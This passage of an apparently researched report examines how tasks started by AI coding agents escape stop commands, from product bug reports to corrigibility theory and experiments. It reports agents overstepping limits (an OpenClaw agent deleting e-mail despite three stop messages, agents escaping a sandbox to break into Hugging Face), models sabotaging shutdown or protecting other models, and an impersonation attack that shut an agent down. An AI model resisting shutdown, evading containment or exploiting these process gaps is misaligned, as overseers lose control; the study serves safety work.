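The patch replaced that function with `killpg`, which signals the whole group. This handles the common case, but a helper that has started its own session would still survive, as `sleep 2000` did in the earlier example script. The change also applies only to Unix, so it would not have ended the PowerShell script in Cursor.

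*Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user's report on Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes an agent running a set of Python tests on a Mac. The tests printed their final result, 49 passes in about ten seconds, but Antigravity still listed the task as running. The Stop Task and Cancel Task buttons had no visible effect. The tests appeared to have ended, but processes named "log" kept using the processor until the user force-quit them.

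The user suspected that these processes belonged to the part of Antigravity that captures a command's output. The fault occurred with three models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so the model was probably not the cause. The user also worried that an agent might start a duplicate of any task that still seemed active.

Claude Code had a different problem, which was that stopped work could start again. Its background sessions run under a supervisor, a separate program that restarts a session when it stops responding. According to release notes that Anthropic had published by early July 2026, the command `claude stop` could be silently undone if it arrived while a background agent was restarting. Anthropic also found that after a restart, a session could repeat a turn the user had cancelled with the Esc key. Both were failures at the fourth point, where a task ends but comes back, and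 Anthropic fixed them.

### Leftovers that nobody had tried to stop

Many other reports describe processes that remained after an agent had finished with them. In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a Cursor user found test programs still running after the conversations that started them had ended. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue with the agent's background processes.

The user solved the problem without waiting for a fix. The test command watched for code changes, so it would never have exited on its own. The user wrote a second command that ran the tests once and exited, and told the agent to use it. The original command was behaving as designed, so part of the fault lay in the choice of command.

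*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes a case from May 2026 that used more processor time. The user who reported it, who was running Linux inside Windows, found four test runs that had each been using about 100% of a processor core for between 19 and more than 25 hours, a total of at least 76 hours of processor time. The system's `init` process had adopted the orphaned runs, and none of them appeared in Cursor's terminal panel, even after the user had closed and reopened the editor.

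It isn't clear whether these test runs had escaped, because a user who closes an editor may or may not mean to end everything it started. The user also found that some commands began with `kill` and a process number, followed by a new test run, so the agent had apparently tried to end a hung test before starting the next one. If that `kill` didn't end the hung test, then a stop command had failed without the user knowing.

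Cursor's staff explained that the sandbox, a layer that restricts what the agent's commands can do, sometimes hung while starting. The agent then tried again, and Cursor did not clean up the earlier attempt. As a workaround, they suggested switching to an older terminal tool with no sandbox, which avoided new orphans but gave up some security. To remove the orphans already running, they suggested a command that kills every process with `bun test` in its command line, including any tests the user had started on purpose.

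Claude Code's subagents can leave processes behind too. In early February 2026, a user reported in *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026) that every subagent left a process in memory after finishing, until the computer ran out of memory and crashed. The same version of Claude Code cleaned up properly in the Mac's own terminal, and Cursor's staff thought this pointed to a bug in Cursor's terminal.

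SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* summarises another report about Claude Code. Subagent processes remained after the main session crashed, timed out, exited normally or was interrupted with Ctrl+C. Only Ctrl+C is plainly a stop command, so a count of these processes would include many that nobody had told to stop. The summary attributes the fault to the settings of OpenClaw, a different product, so its diagnosis is doubtful.

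OpenAI's coding agent Codex has had a similar problem with the helper programs that connect it to outside tools. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes computers where workflows with subagents had left behind hundreds of these processes, which together used ten gigabytes of memory or more.

### Finished tasks that still looked active

Sometimes the work has ended and only the display is wrong. *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing* describes a case from July 2026 in which Cursor still showed three subagents as "Starting up" about two hours after they had finished. Pressing Stop All did not remove them from the panel. The records on disk showed that all three had ended successfully, and the main agent had already used their results.

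Cursor's staff gave much the same explanation a few weeks later in *CLI*, a thread about Cursor's terminal version. The user had seen many tasks that seemed never to finish. The staff thought the subagents had most likely completed their work, and that the task list contained leftover entries from interrupted or repeated calls.

A user can't easily distinguish this from an escape by looking at the screen, because in both cases the task appears to be running and the stop button has no effect. To tell the difference, someone has to check the operating system's list of processes or the agent's own records. The Antigravity report includes both problems, since the display was apparently wrong about the tests but some related processes were still running.

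| Product and version | Date of build, report or fix | Had anyone sent a stop? | What was still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.7.33 | October 2025 | yes | a PowerShell script |
| Cursor 2.2.44 | December 2025 | no | test programs |
| Zed | January 2026 | yes | programs started by the shell |
| Claude Code 2.1.29 in Cursor 2.4.27 | February 2026 | no | a process for each finished subagent |
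| Cursor 3.5.17 | May 2026 | unclear | four test runs |
| Claude Code, background sessions | by July 2026 | yes | agents or turns that had restarted |
| Antigravity 2.3.1 | 2026 | yes | "log" processes |
| Cursor 3.12.17 | July 2026 | yes | nothing |

### Why these reports don't give a rate

Four of the eight rows describe live work that continued or restarted after a stop. The rows don't measure how often stops fail because, like the bug reports that Sethi and colleagues collected, they leave out the sessions that ended cleanly. The failures could affect one session in a hundred or one in ten million.

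Release notes don't give failure rates either. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate them, because their aim was to find weaknesses.

The makers of these tools are better placed to measure this. When a user sends OpenClaw's `/stop` command, the program reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. If many users agreed to share those two numbers, the project could calculate the share of subagents that `/stop` fails to stop. That figure would leave out ordinary programs that the agent deliberately started in the background, because `/stop` doesn't cover them.

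### The agent that kept clearing an inbox

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced her explanation and a screenshot of the chat.

The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can keep working. She wrote that this lost her original instruction. The agent then began running commands to clear out old e-mail.

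At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which contained a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of e-mails were lost, but the OECD labels that summary as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says the agent reportedly tried to delete Yue's e-mails. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reported that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

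This was an escaped task, whatever the number. Its principal sent three clear instructions to stop, and the work continued for at least two minutes after the first. The screenshot doesn't show where the stop failed. Her messages may have been waiting while a command ran, or the model may have received them and carried on.

### Text stops and enforced stops

A user can tell an agent to stop in two ways that look almost the same on the screen. With a text stop, the program adds the user's message to the conversation, and the work ends only if the model responds by ending it. With an enforced stop, the program recognises the instruction and ends the agent's loop without calling the model.

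A text stop has the usual weaknesses of cooperative cancellation. It has no effect until the model's next step, and even then the model may misread it or give more weight to its original task. (Whether models sometimes resist shutdown is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments.) An enforced stop avoids these problems, but only if the user sends it in the form the program expects.

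OpenClaw already had enforced stops when Yue's agent ran out of control. *Slash Commands* (2026), OpenClaw's documentation from the month before, explains that commands beginning with a slash go to the Gateway, the program between the chat apps and the model. OpenClaw also recognised some plain phrases, but apparently not yet the ones Yue used, because OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post.

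The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three messages Yue sent. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, so "Stop deleting my e-mail" would go to the model as ordinary text. This rule presumably prevents a sentence such as "remind me to stop at the shop" from ending the agent's work, but a frightened user is unlikely to remember which phrases work.

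A setting determines how OpenClaw handles an ordinary message sent during a run. By default, OpenClaw passes the message to the model at the next step. Under "followup", the message waits until the current run is over, so a message asking the agent to stop would arrive after the work it was supposed to prevent. Under "interrupt", any new message ends the current run.

Claude Code makes a similar distinction. If a user replies to a background session with exactly `/stop`, the session ends at once, while most other replies join a queue. Shell jobs appear on the same screen but have no agent to stop, so Claude Code sends `/stop` to the running command as typed input.

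An enforced stop may still miss some of the work. In OpenClaw, `/stop` ends the agent's current work and its active subagents, including any that those subagents started. It does not end commands that the agent deliberately started in the background. OpenClaw advises asking the agent to run a kill command for those, so stopping them involves the model again. A user who wants to end everything may therefore have to use `/stop` and then send the agent a text request.

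Whether subagents keep running also depends on how the session ends. In OpenClaw, they continue if their parent agent finishes its work or reaches its time limit. Restarting OpenClaw doesn't reliably stop them either, because it is designed to resume subagents that a restart interrupted, except those the user had explicitly stopped.

### Loops in a two-week experiment

Nobody in *Agents of Chaos* reported an enforced stop that failed, but the study does show how easily an agent can create work with no end. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in a group of OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, e-mail account and access to a command line. In one series of tests, somebody who did not own the agents made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

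1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and finished.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file while monitoring that same file for changes. Ash started two background scripts, neither of which had any condition for ending, and reported that the setup was complete.
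3. The researcher had Ash start a conversation with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always ask a further question. They were still doing so at least nine days later.

In the second attempt, the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash listed problems, including that the scripts would be hard to kill later. It left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

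The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, or roughly 45,000 English words. That is so few for nine days that the conversation might never have reached a spending limit. Flux had also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. If the owner had blocked the model, the conversation would have ended, but Ash's two scripts would have kept running.

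The study doesn't report that any of these loops kept running after someone tried to stop them. The scripts were abandoned tasks if nobody needed them. The conversation is harder to classify because the agents were doing what a researcher had asked, but that researcher had no right to spend the owner's money.

In an earlier incident, which gave the researchers the idea for these tests, an owner stopped an agent that was not in a loop. The owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

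In another of the study's tests, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a chat server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to ignore new messages or end its own loop, so these announcements did not stop it. An agent's statement that it has stopped is therefore weak evidence that it has.

A stop instruction sent as text can also come from someone with no authority to give it. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted an instruction to shut down. An agent that obeys any convincing request to stop is easier for both its principal and strangers to shut down.

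### Sessions that are meant to continue

Some agents keep working after the user has left because the user wants them to. A supervisor process keeps Claude Code's background sessions running after the user closes the terminal, and they resume when the computer wakes from sleep. Shutting the computer down stops them.

Leaving a background session never ends it, even if the user presses Ctrl+C twice or types `/exit`, which would close the program in an ordinary session. To end a background session from inside, the user has to type `/stop`. Someone used to ordinary sessions could easily leave an agent working without realising it, much like a user who closes the last window of Edge.

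Anthropic has added some protection against this in Claude Code. If a user exits an ordinary session while subagents are running, Claude Code warns that their work will stop and offers to move it to the background. It also lists background sessions on a single screen, though it doesn't list subagents separately. When memory runs short, it ends idle background shell commands, according to Anthropic's release notes. This would not have ended the four test runs in Cursor, because they were busy.

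Anthropic's products differ in how they handle scheduled work. Claude Code's `/loop` command makes the agent repeat a task, and the next repetition will start on time even if the user has left the session. In Cowork, scheduled tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open, as Willison (2026) noted when the feature came out. If the app was closed when a task was due, Cowork would run it when the user next opened the app.

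Claude Code can run a loop in which the agent chooses when to take its next turn. If the agent finished a turn without choosing a time, Claude Code used to schedule another turn anyway. Anthropic changed this on 6 November 2026, so the loop now ends instead (Anthropic, 2026). Like a lease, the loop now expires unless it is renewed. But the agent renews it, so a loop that its user has forgotten can continue for as long as the agent keeps scheduling turns.

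## Is ordinary software a fair guide to AI agents?

Ordinary software has a much longer record of tasks that outlive their creators than AI agents have, and one reason to rely on that record is that a command run by an agent starts an ordinary process. Linux treats the process the same way whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the command, so a signal sent only to the parent doesn't reach its children. A cron job also runs the same way whoever added it. A task can therefore keep running without the agent intending it. Zed's Stop button left programs running because Zed signalled one process instead of a group, and the same thing would have happened with any model.

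The methods for stopping ordinary software also apply to AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) points out that a model only produces output, which a program must turn into action. That program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures such as revoking a credential or closing an account will stop it, whatever the model produces. But Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent.

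This argument shows that attempts to stop agents' tasks can fail in the same ways as in ordinary software, though not necessarily at the same rate. The rate also depends on how many tasks there are, how the agent starts them and who can reach them.

### Reasons to expect more escapes

One person can start far more work through agents than by hand. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in a single test of its models' hacking abilities, according to Perez. If one background job in 1,000 keeps running after a stop command, someone who stops five jobs will nearly always end them all, but someone who stops 1,000 should expect about one to keep running. People also tend to know about the jobs they started themselves.

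An ordinary program usually starts its helpers the same way every time, so its developers can test whether the stop button also stops them. But an agent writes a new command for each situation. It might run a slow test directly in one session, then run it in the background in the next because the first run timed out. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding-agent system in which the main agent and its subagents share one abort signal, so a user can interrupt them all together. That should work well for subagents, but the signal wouldn't stop a cron job that one of them had created.

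Work can also spread across several organisations. In OpenAI's July test, the agents broke out of their isolated environment and reached the internet, and about 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out of its systems, but it couldn't send them a stop command because it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

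Perez sees this as a general problem. The developer of a model, the company using the agent and the operator of the servers can each stop only part of the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends reliably tracking every sub-process that agents have started or delegated to other agents. That would be hard for the many companies that don't know how many servers they have.

An agent may also restart something that its user has stopped. Suppose a user kills a long test run but leaves the agent working. The agent finds that the run ended without a result and is still instructed to make the tests pass, so it starts another. A supervisor program would also restart the run, but with the same command, whereas the agent might use a different command or machine, and the user would have to find the run again. It is therefore safer to stop the agent before its programs, although the agent then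 can't help find them.

### Reasons to expect fewer escapes

The company that provides a model can usually cut off the subagents that depend on it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Perez reports. Any agent that relied on them lost its model, wherever it was running. Nobody could shut down the Conficker worm this way, because each copy ran without outside help. But the withdrawal also cut off agents that people wanted, and some agents could presumably have switched to another model.

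Providers may get faster at this. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* also describes a US House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. Neither an automated shutdown at OpenAI nor an order to a provider would stop a model that someone runs on their own computer.

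AI agents often leave better records too. An agent's transcript normally includes the commands it ran, while a company may have no record of why someone added a cron job. But the transcript may not show what those commands started. If it contains `make test`, for example, someone still has to check the operating system for any helper processes that `make test` launched.

Many agents work in a sandbox. If the sandbox is a separate virtual machine, deleting it ends every process on it, including those that have started their own sessions. This is probably the best protection against leftover processes, but it doesn't end anything the agent has set up elsewhere, such as another rented server. A sandbox can also fail, as OpenAI's agents showed.

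A user can also tell an agent to list and shut down everything it has started. An ordinary shell script can't do this unless its programmer planned for it. The agent's list may be incomplete, though. Compaction made Summer Yue's agent lose an instruction, and it could also make an agent lose track of a background process, so the user should check the list against the operating system's records.

An agent could prepare a clean-up before it is shut down, as OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* suggested in 2023. In the paper's example, somebody turns off an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. A script prepared beforehand could tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. The script has to run after the agent stops, so a rule that everything must end with the agent would also stop the clean-up.

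Subagents are probably easier to stop than ordinary background programs, because they continually depend on something an outsider controls. But when an agent starts an ordinary program, that program is probably harder to stop than one a person started, mainly because the user may not know it exists, though nobody has measured either difference.

### Do agents try to keep running?

Ordinary programs do not try to keep running. A program that ignores SIGTERM does so because of how somebody wrote it. Malware resists removal, but only in ways its makers chose. The history of ordinary software therefore can't show what happens when a system works out for itself how to avoid being stopped. That evidence has to come from experiments with AI models.

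Perez summarises work by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

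The resistance may not show a drive to survive. The models had conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and may not have known which took priority. When other researchers ran a similar test with instructions that clearly put shutdown first, the resistance disappeared. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about earlier self-preservation experiments, including some in which models resorted to blackmail. The behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and it almost vanished without them. Perez adds that the situations are artificial, that the models often suspect a test, and that there are no figures for how often this happens in real use.

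These objections matter a lot for predicting what future models might do, but less to a user whose agent won't stop, because an agent that carries on due to ambiguous instructions has still escaped their control.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary situations. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, added a request to stop, and noted what the model did next. They used seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

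The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% for recordings of real developers working with an agent.

In a separate set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake stop requests in files and data that the agents read during their tasks, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

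| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

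When models can't check who sent a stop request, those that are hard for strangers to stop also tend to be hard for their principals to stop. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also failed to comply with almost a quarter of the genuine, unsigned ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both kinds. Much apparent resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, which a signature check can mostly remove.

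Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the recorded sessions of real developers came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In another test, it treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster, although the message told it to stop immediately. In 18.5% of the developer-session failures with a recorded reason, the agent made something closer to a clerical error, agreeing to stop but choosing the option for postponing.

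These rates apply only to stop requests sent as text. Biyani and colleagues recorded the model's immediate response and blocked any commands it tried to run, so they did not test whether a second request would have worked. As they point out, a reply that agrees to terminate doesn't show that any process has ended for good. An agent could comply with the request and still leave a test program running. They also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent its operator from sending a request.

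The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate the transcripts on a scale where 1 means certainly a test. These models rated the transcripts based on standard tasks as almost certainly tests. The developer sessions scored lower, averaging 0.43 without the stop request and 0.79 with it.

Other experiments suggest that one agent may interfere when somebody tries to stop another. Kahn describes work at two University of California campuses in which seven models evaluated or managed other models at a fictional company. Doing the job properly would have led to the other model's shutdown, and all seven acted to some degree to prevent it. The prompts did not stress any goal, so DeepMind's explanation doesn't easily apply. The researchers don't know the cause, but list role-playing and patterns in the training data among the possibilities.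 If the same thing happens in real use, sending a stop command through a supervising agent would be risky.

Little resistance has been reported outside experiments so far. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported AI incidents and found resistance in only two. These involved a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a drive to survive. But only about 10% of the incidents involved agentic systems, and many of those were vehicles or robots, so the results provide little evidence about current software agents.

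Perez also treats the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that resistance now occurs outside the laboratory. The agents did defeat measures meant to contain them. But investigators thought the agents' main aim was to understand the program scoring them, and Perez does not describe them evading a stop command.

An agent that tried to keep running could probably do so through the same gaps that leave ordinary programs running by accident. Ordinary software can show where those gaps are, but not how often an agent would use them on purpose.

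### Must whatever an agent creates also stop?

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) addressed this question before today's agents existed. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. One of their conditions is that any new agents the system creates must be corrigible too.

They studied an imaginary agent that gets one score for doing its job and another for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 points, there is an even chance that somebody presses the button, and disabling the button costs one point:

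- If shutting down is worth 2 points, leaving the button alone earns 6 points on average and disabling it earns 9, so the agent disables it.
- If shutting down is worth 20 points, the agent does best by getting somebody to press the button.
- If shutting down is worth 10 points, the agent has no reason to interfere with the button.

Equal scores, an approach researchers call utility indifference, give the agent no reason to make sure its helpers can be stopped. If a helper without a stop button is slightly easier to build, the agent will build that one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the same criticism. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions.

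"Corrigibility" (2015) says that simple agents are easy to program to shut down, and that problems arise only once an agent is capable enough to consider options such as building new agents without shutdown buttons. That is fair for a single program, but a three-line shell script can leave a child process running after somebody kills the script. The requirement that any new systems can also be shut down therefore fails in much simpler programs than the paper might lead one to expect.

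Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a newer solution. The agent can refuse changes, including shutdown, without effort, so it has no reason to work to prevent them. Its reward for each action is calculated as if it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore does its job as before but accepts shutdown. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating new agents that are not corrigible, larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them.

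In an experiment with three language models, prompts based on this idea reduced how often a model disabled its monitor, from 73% of runs to 1%. The experiment did not involve agents creating other agents. Extending the idea to new agents also assumes that the designer already knows which actions create uncorrigible ones. Hudson suggests that, for now, these actions could be defined as training a neural network on an uncorrigible goal, a definition that would not cover starting a background script.

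Other theorists leave the question out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions in Soares and colleagues' definition but sets aside the one about new systems to focus on whether the agent itself shuts down.

OpenAI took a more practical approach in its 2023 paper, writing that the ability to turn an agent off should probably extend to every subagent it starts, and that the original user should be able to end them all. It also suggested that the company deploying the agent and the data-centre operator should be able to step in if the user can't or won't. But it left open how to ensure that agents start only subagents that people can turn off. The proposal also mentions only subagents, so it doesn't clearly cover ordinary programs such as a nightly cron job.

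*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to covering such leftovers. It recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects there. A cron job would count as one of those effects. This seems better than relying on each agent to create only things that can be stopped, because shutting down a control group or virtual machine can end leftover programs whether the agent left them by mistake or on purpose.

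### Which parts of the record carry over?

Evidence about process trees applies best to agents, because agents use the same system calls and the same failures have already appeared in Zed. Evidence about scheduled jobs applies almost as well. A cron job that an agent wrote will run every night, just like Ana's, and it may be harder to find anyone who remembers what it was for.

Some causes of forgotten cloud resources, such as missing owners and references to deleted servers, also apply to agents, but the measured shares do not. Koomey and Taylor's finding that 30% of servers were comatose reflects how people in particular companies bought and forgot machines. Agents might forget more machines, or they might leave far fewer unused if instructed to delete unused ones every week.

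The cancellation bugs that Sethi and colleagues describe are a reasonable guide to the programs that run agents, because those programs also have to pass a cancel request through many layers of code. The bugs are of little use for predicting how the model itself will respond, since it can read a stop request correctly and still decide to finish its work first.

Worms are the weakest guide to AI agents, because most worms spread without permission, while an agent usually runs openly on a machine that somebody pays for. The Xerox worm is an exception, since it had permission to run on its host machines. It replaced any segment that stopped responding, which is a useful warning for anyone designing agents that restart one another. Worms in general would become more relevant if agents began copying themselves onto other people's computers.

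## How often would tasks started by AI escape a stop command?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often tasks started by AI agents escape a stop command in everyday use. Several researchers have issued stop commands in experiments and checked what was still running afterwards. Their results show which kinds of stop fail in particular products, but not how often users run into those failures.

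### What planted stops have found

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six widely used frameworks for building agents handle a cancel. A small program, with no language model involved, started a tool, cancelled the run, and recorded whether the tool's action still took place after the framework had confirmed the cancel. The action still took place in at least one set-up of every framework. Five of the frameworks ran the tool on a separate thread, which they couldn't interrupt. In three of those five, tools written as asynchronous code did stop properly. Such code hands back control whenever it waits and can receive a cancel at that point.

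*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three coding agents stop their own background tasks, with five runs for each agent. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running as an orphan. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the process. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. All three agents used the same model, so the difference came from the programs around it.

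The result can also depend on which part of a program the user stops. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, Joshi's desktop program for running agents. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three runs. When Joshi instead killed the process that runs the agent, the command also stopped in all three runs.

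In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) shut down three Claude Code agents mid-task and counted the processes still running ten seconds later. Killing only each agent's first process left half of the processes running, still holding about 525 megabytes of memory. Shutting the agents down through tmux, or through Muku's own tool MemMux, left none running.

Other experiments test whether the model obeys a request. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), the output of one of the agent's tools included a notice telling it to halt. Agents built on six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those 28 were with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the surrounding program ended the agent's loop as soon as the notice appeared, the agent stopped in all 120 trials, as the program's design guaranteed. Biyani and colleagues found much better compliance with text requests, but they used mostly newer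 models and sent a request the agent could verify. Neither experiment checked whether programs the agent had already started were still running.

### The record in one table

The table lists these results beside the main figures from ordinary software. The 25% figure for servers combines Koomey and Taylor's two samples but excludes the later clean-up at four of the facilities.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of | Had anyone sent a stop? |
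|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and Taylor | 25% | servers with no activity for six months | physical servers at 12 facilities | not recorded |
| Koomey and Taylor | about 30% | virtual machines with no activity for six months | virtual machines | not recorded |
| Saioc and colleagues | 252 | stuck goroutines at Uber in 24 hours | no total given | no |
| Frieß and colleagues | 20,904 | hijacked web addresses | 3.1 million names monitored | the original resource had already gone |
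| Sethi and colleagues | 41% | bugs in which a task did not respond properly to a cancel | 156 bug reports | yes |
| Mohammed and colleagues | 12,501 a day | devices infected with Mozi in 2025 | unknown | yes, but many probably caught it later |
| Biyani and colleagues | 0.8% to 3.6% | failures to comply with a signed text request | tests on recorded tasks | yes |
| Munirathinam | 92 | agents that carried on after a text request | 120 trials | yes |
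| Munirathinam | 0 | agents that carried on after an enforced stop | 120 trials | yes |
| Khan | 6 | frameworks in which a cancelled tool could still act | 6 frameworks | yes |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | Claude Code tasks that outlived their stop | 5 runs | yes |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | Codex CLI tasks that outlived their stop | 5 runs | yes |
| Joshi | 3 | commands that finished after Ctrl-C | 3 runs | yes |
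| Muku | half | processes left after killing only the first process of each agent | processes of 3 agents | yes |

Most of the rows for ordinary software lack the number of tasks that somebody tried to stop, the number that kept running, or both. The experiments with agents include both numbers, but the researchers chose the cases, often because they expected to find a weakness.

Khan's work also shows how much the choice of cases matters. In a second experiment, real models worked through three tasks that Khan picked because they tended to trigger a fault in LangGraph, one of the six frameworks. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead while LangGraph was supposed to be waiting for a person's approval. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o and in none of 300 with DeepSeek's model. But on customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, models mostly carried out sensitive actions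 one at a time, so the fault seldom had a chance to occur.

The samples are also tiny. Li and colleagues note that five failures in five runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as 57%. By the same calculation, Codex CLI's record of no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 43%. Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures, including two about cancelled runs that carried on, but nobody knows how many cancellations worked.

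### Turning a stock into a rate

The percentages for idle servers, which look more like a rate than the other figures do, describe the machines that exist at one time. Forgotten machines stay around longer, so they make up a larger share of those machines than of all the machines people create.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A company creates 1,000 machines a month. It removes 950 of them after three months and forgets the other 50, which run for 24 months before somebody finds them. Once this has gone on for two years, the company has:

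- 950 × 3 = 2,850 machines in use
- 50 × 24 = 1,200 forgotten machines

A survey would show that about 30% of the machines (1,200 of 4,050) were forgotten, although the company forgets only 5% of those it creates.

To work backwards from a survey, let *s* be the forgotten share of the stock, *U* the months that a machine is normally in use, and *D* the months that a forgotten one lasts. The share of new machines that the company forgets is then:

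*f* = *sU* / (*sU* + (1 − *s*)*D*)

The same 30% in a survey can come from very different habits:

| Months in normal use | Months a forgotten machine lasts | Share of new machines forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18% |
| 3 | 24 | 5% |
| 3 | 60 | 2% |
| 36 | 24 | 39% |

Companies often keep physical servers for years, so the last row may be closer than the other three to the data centres that Koomey and Taylor studied. Rented cloud machines would be at the other extreme, because an agent could create and drop them within an hour.

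The forgotten share also depends on how the survey defines "forgotten". If a machine counts only after six months without activity, the survey misses each of the 50 for its first six months and counts 900 instead of 1,200, which lowers the share from 30% to 22%.

The formula also holds only if the company has been creating and losing machines at a steady pace for a long time. Six months after it started, the company in the example would have 2,850 machines in use and only 300 forgotten ones, so just under 10% of its machines would be forgotten. A company that has only recently given its agents access to cloud accounts could therefore find a low share in a survey and still be forgetting machines at the same pace as a company with a 30% share.

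Neither the 30% nor the 5% is an escape rate, because nobody in the example tried to stop a forgotten machine.

### One stop command and 155 tasks

When an agent starts subagents, a stop command may have to pass from each parent to its children. Suppose an agent starts five tasks, each of those starts five more, and each of those 25 starts another five. The first agent then has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 tasks below it, each linked to its parent. Suppose also that each link has a 99% chance of passing on a stop, independently of the other links. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how reliable a typical link is.

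The stop reaches every task only if all 155 links work. The chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.99^155 ≈ 0.79

A task on the third level gets the stop only if three links in a row work, so tasks further down are more likely to miss it. The average number of tasks that the stop doesn't reach is:

5 × (1 − 0.99) + 25 × (1 − 0.99²) + 125 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 4.3

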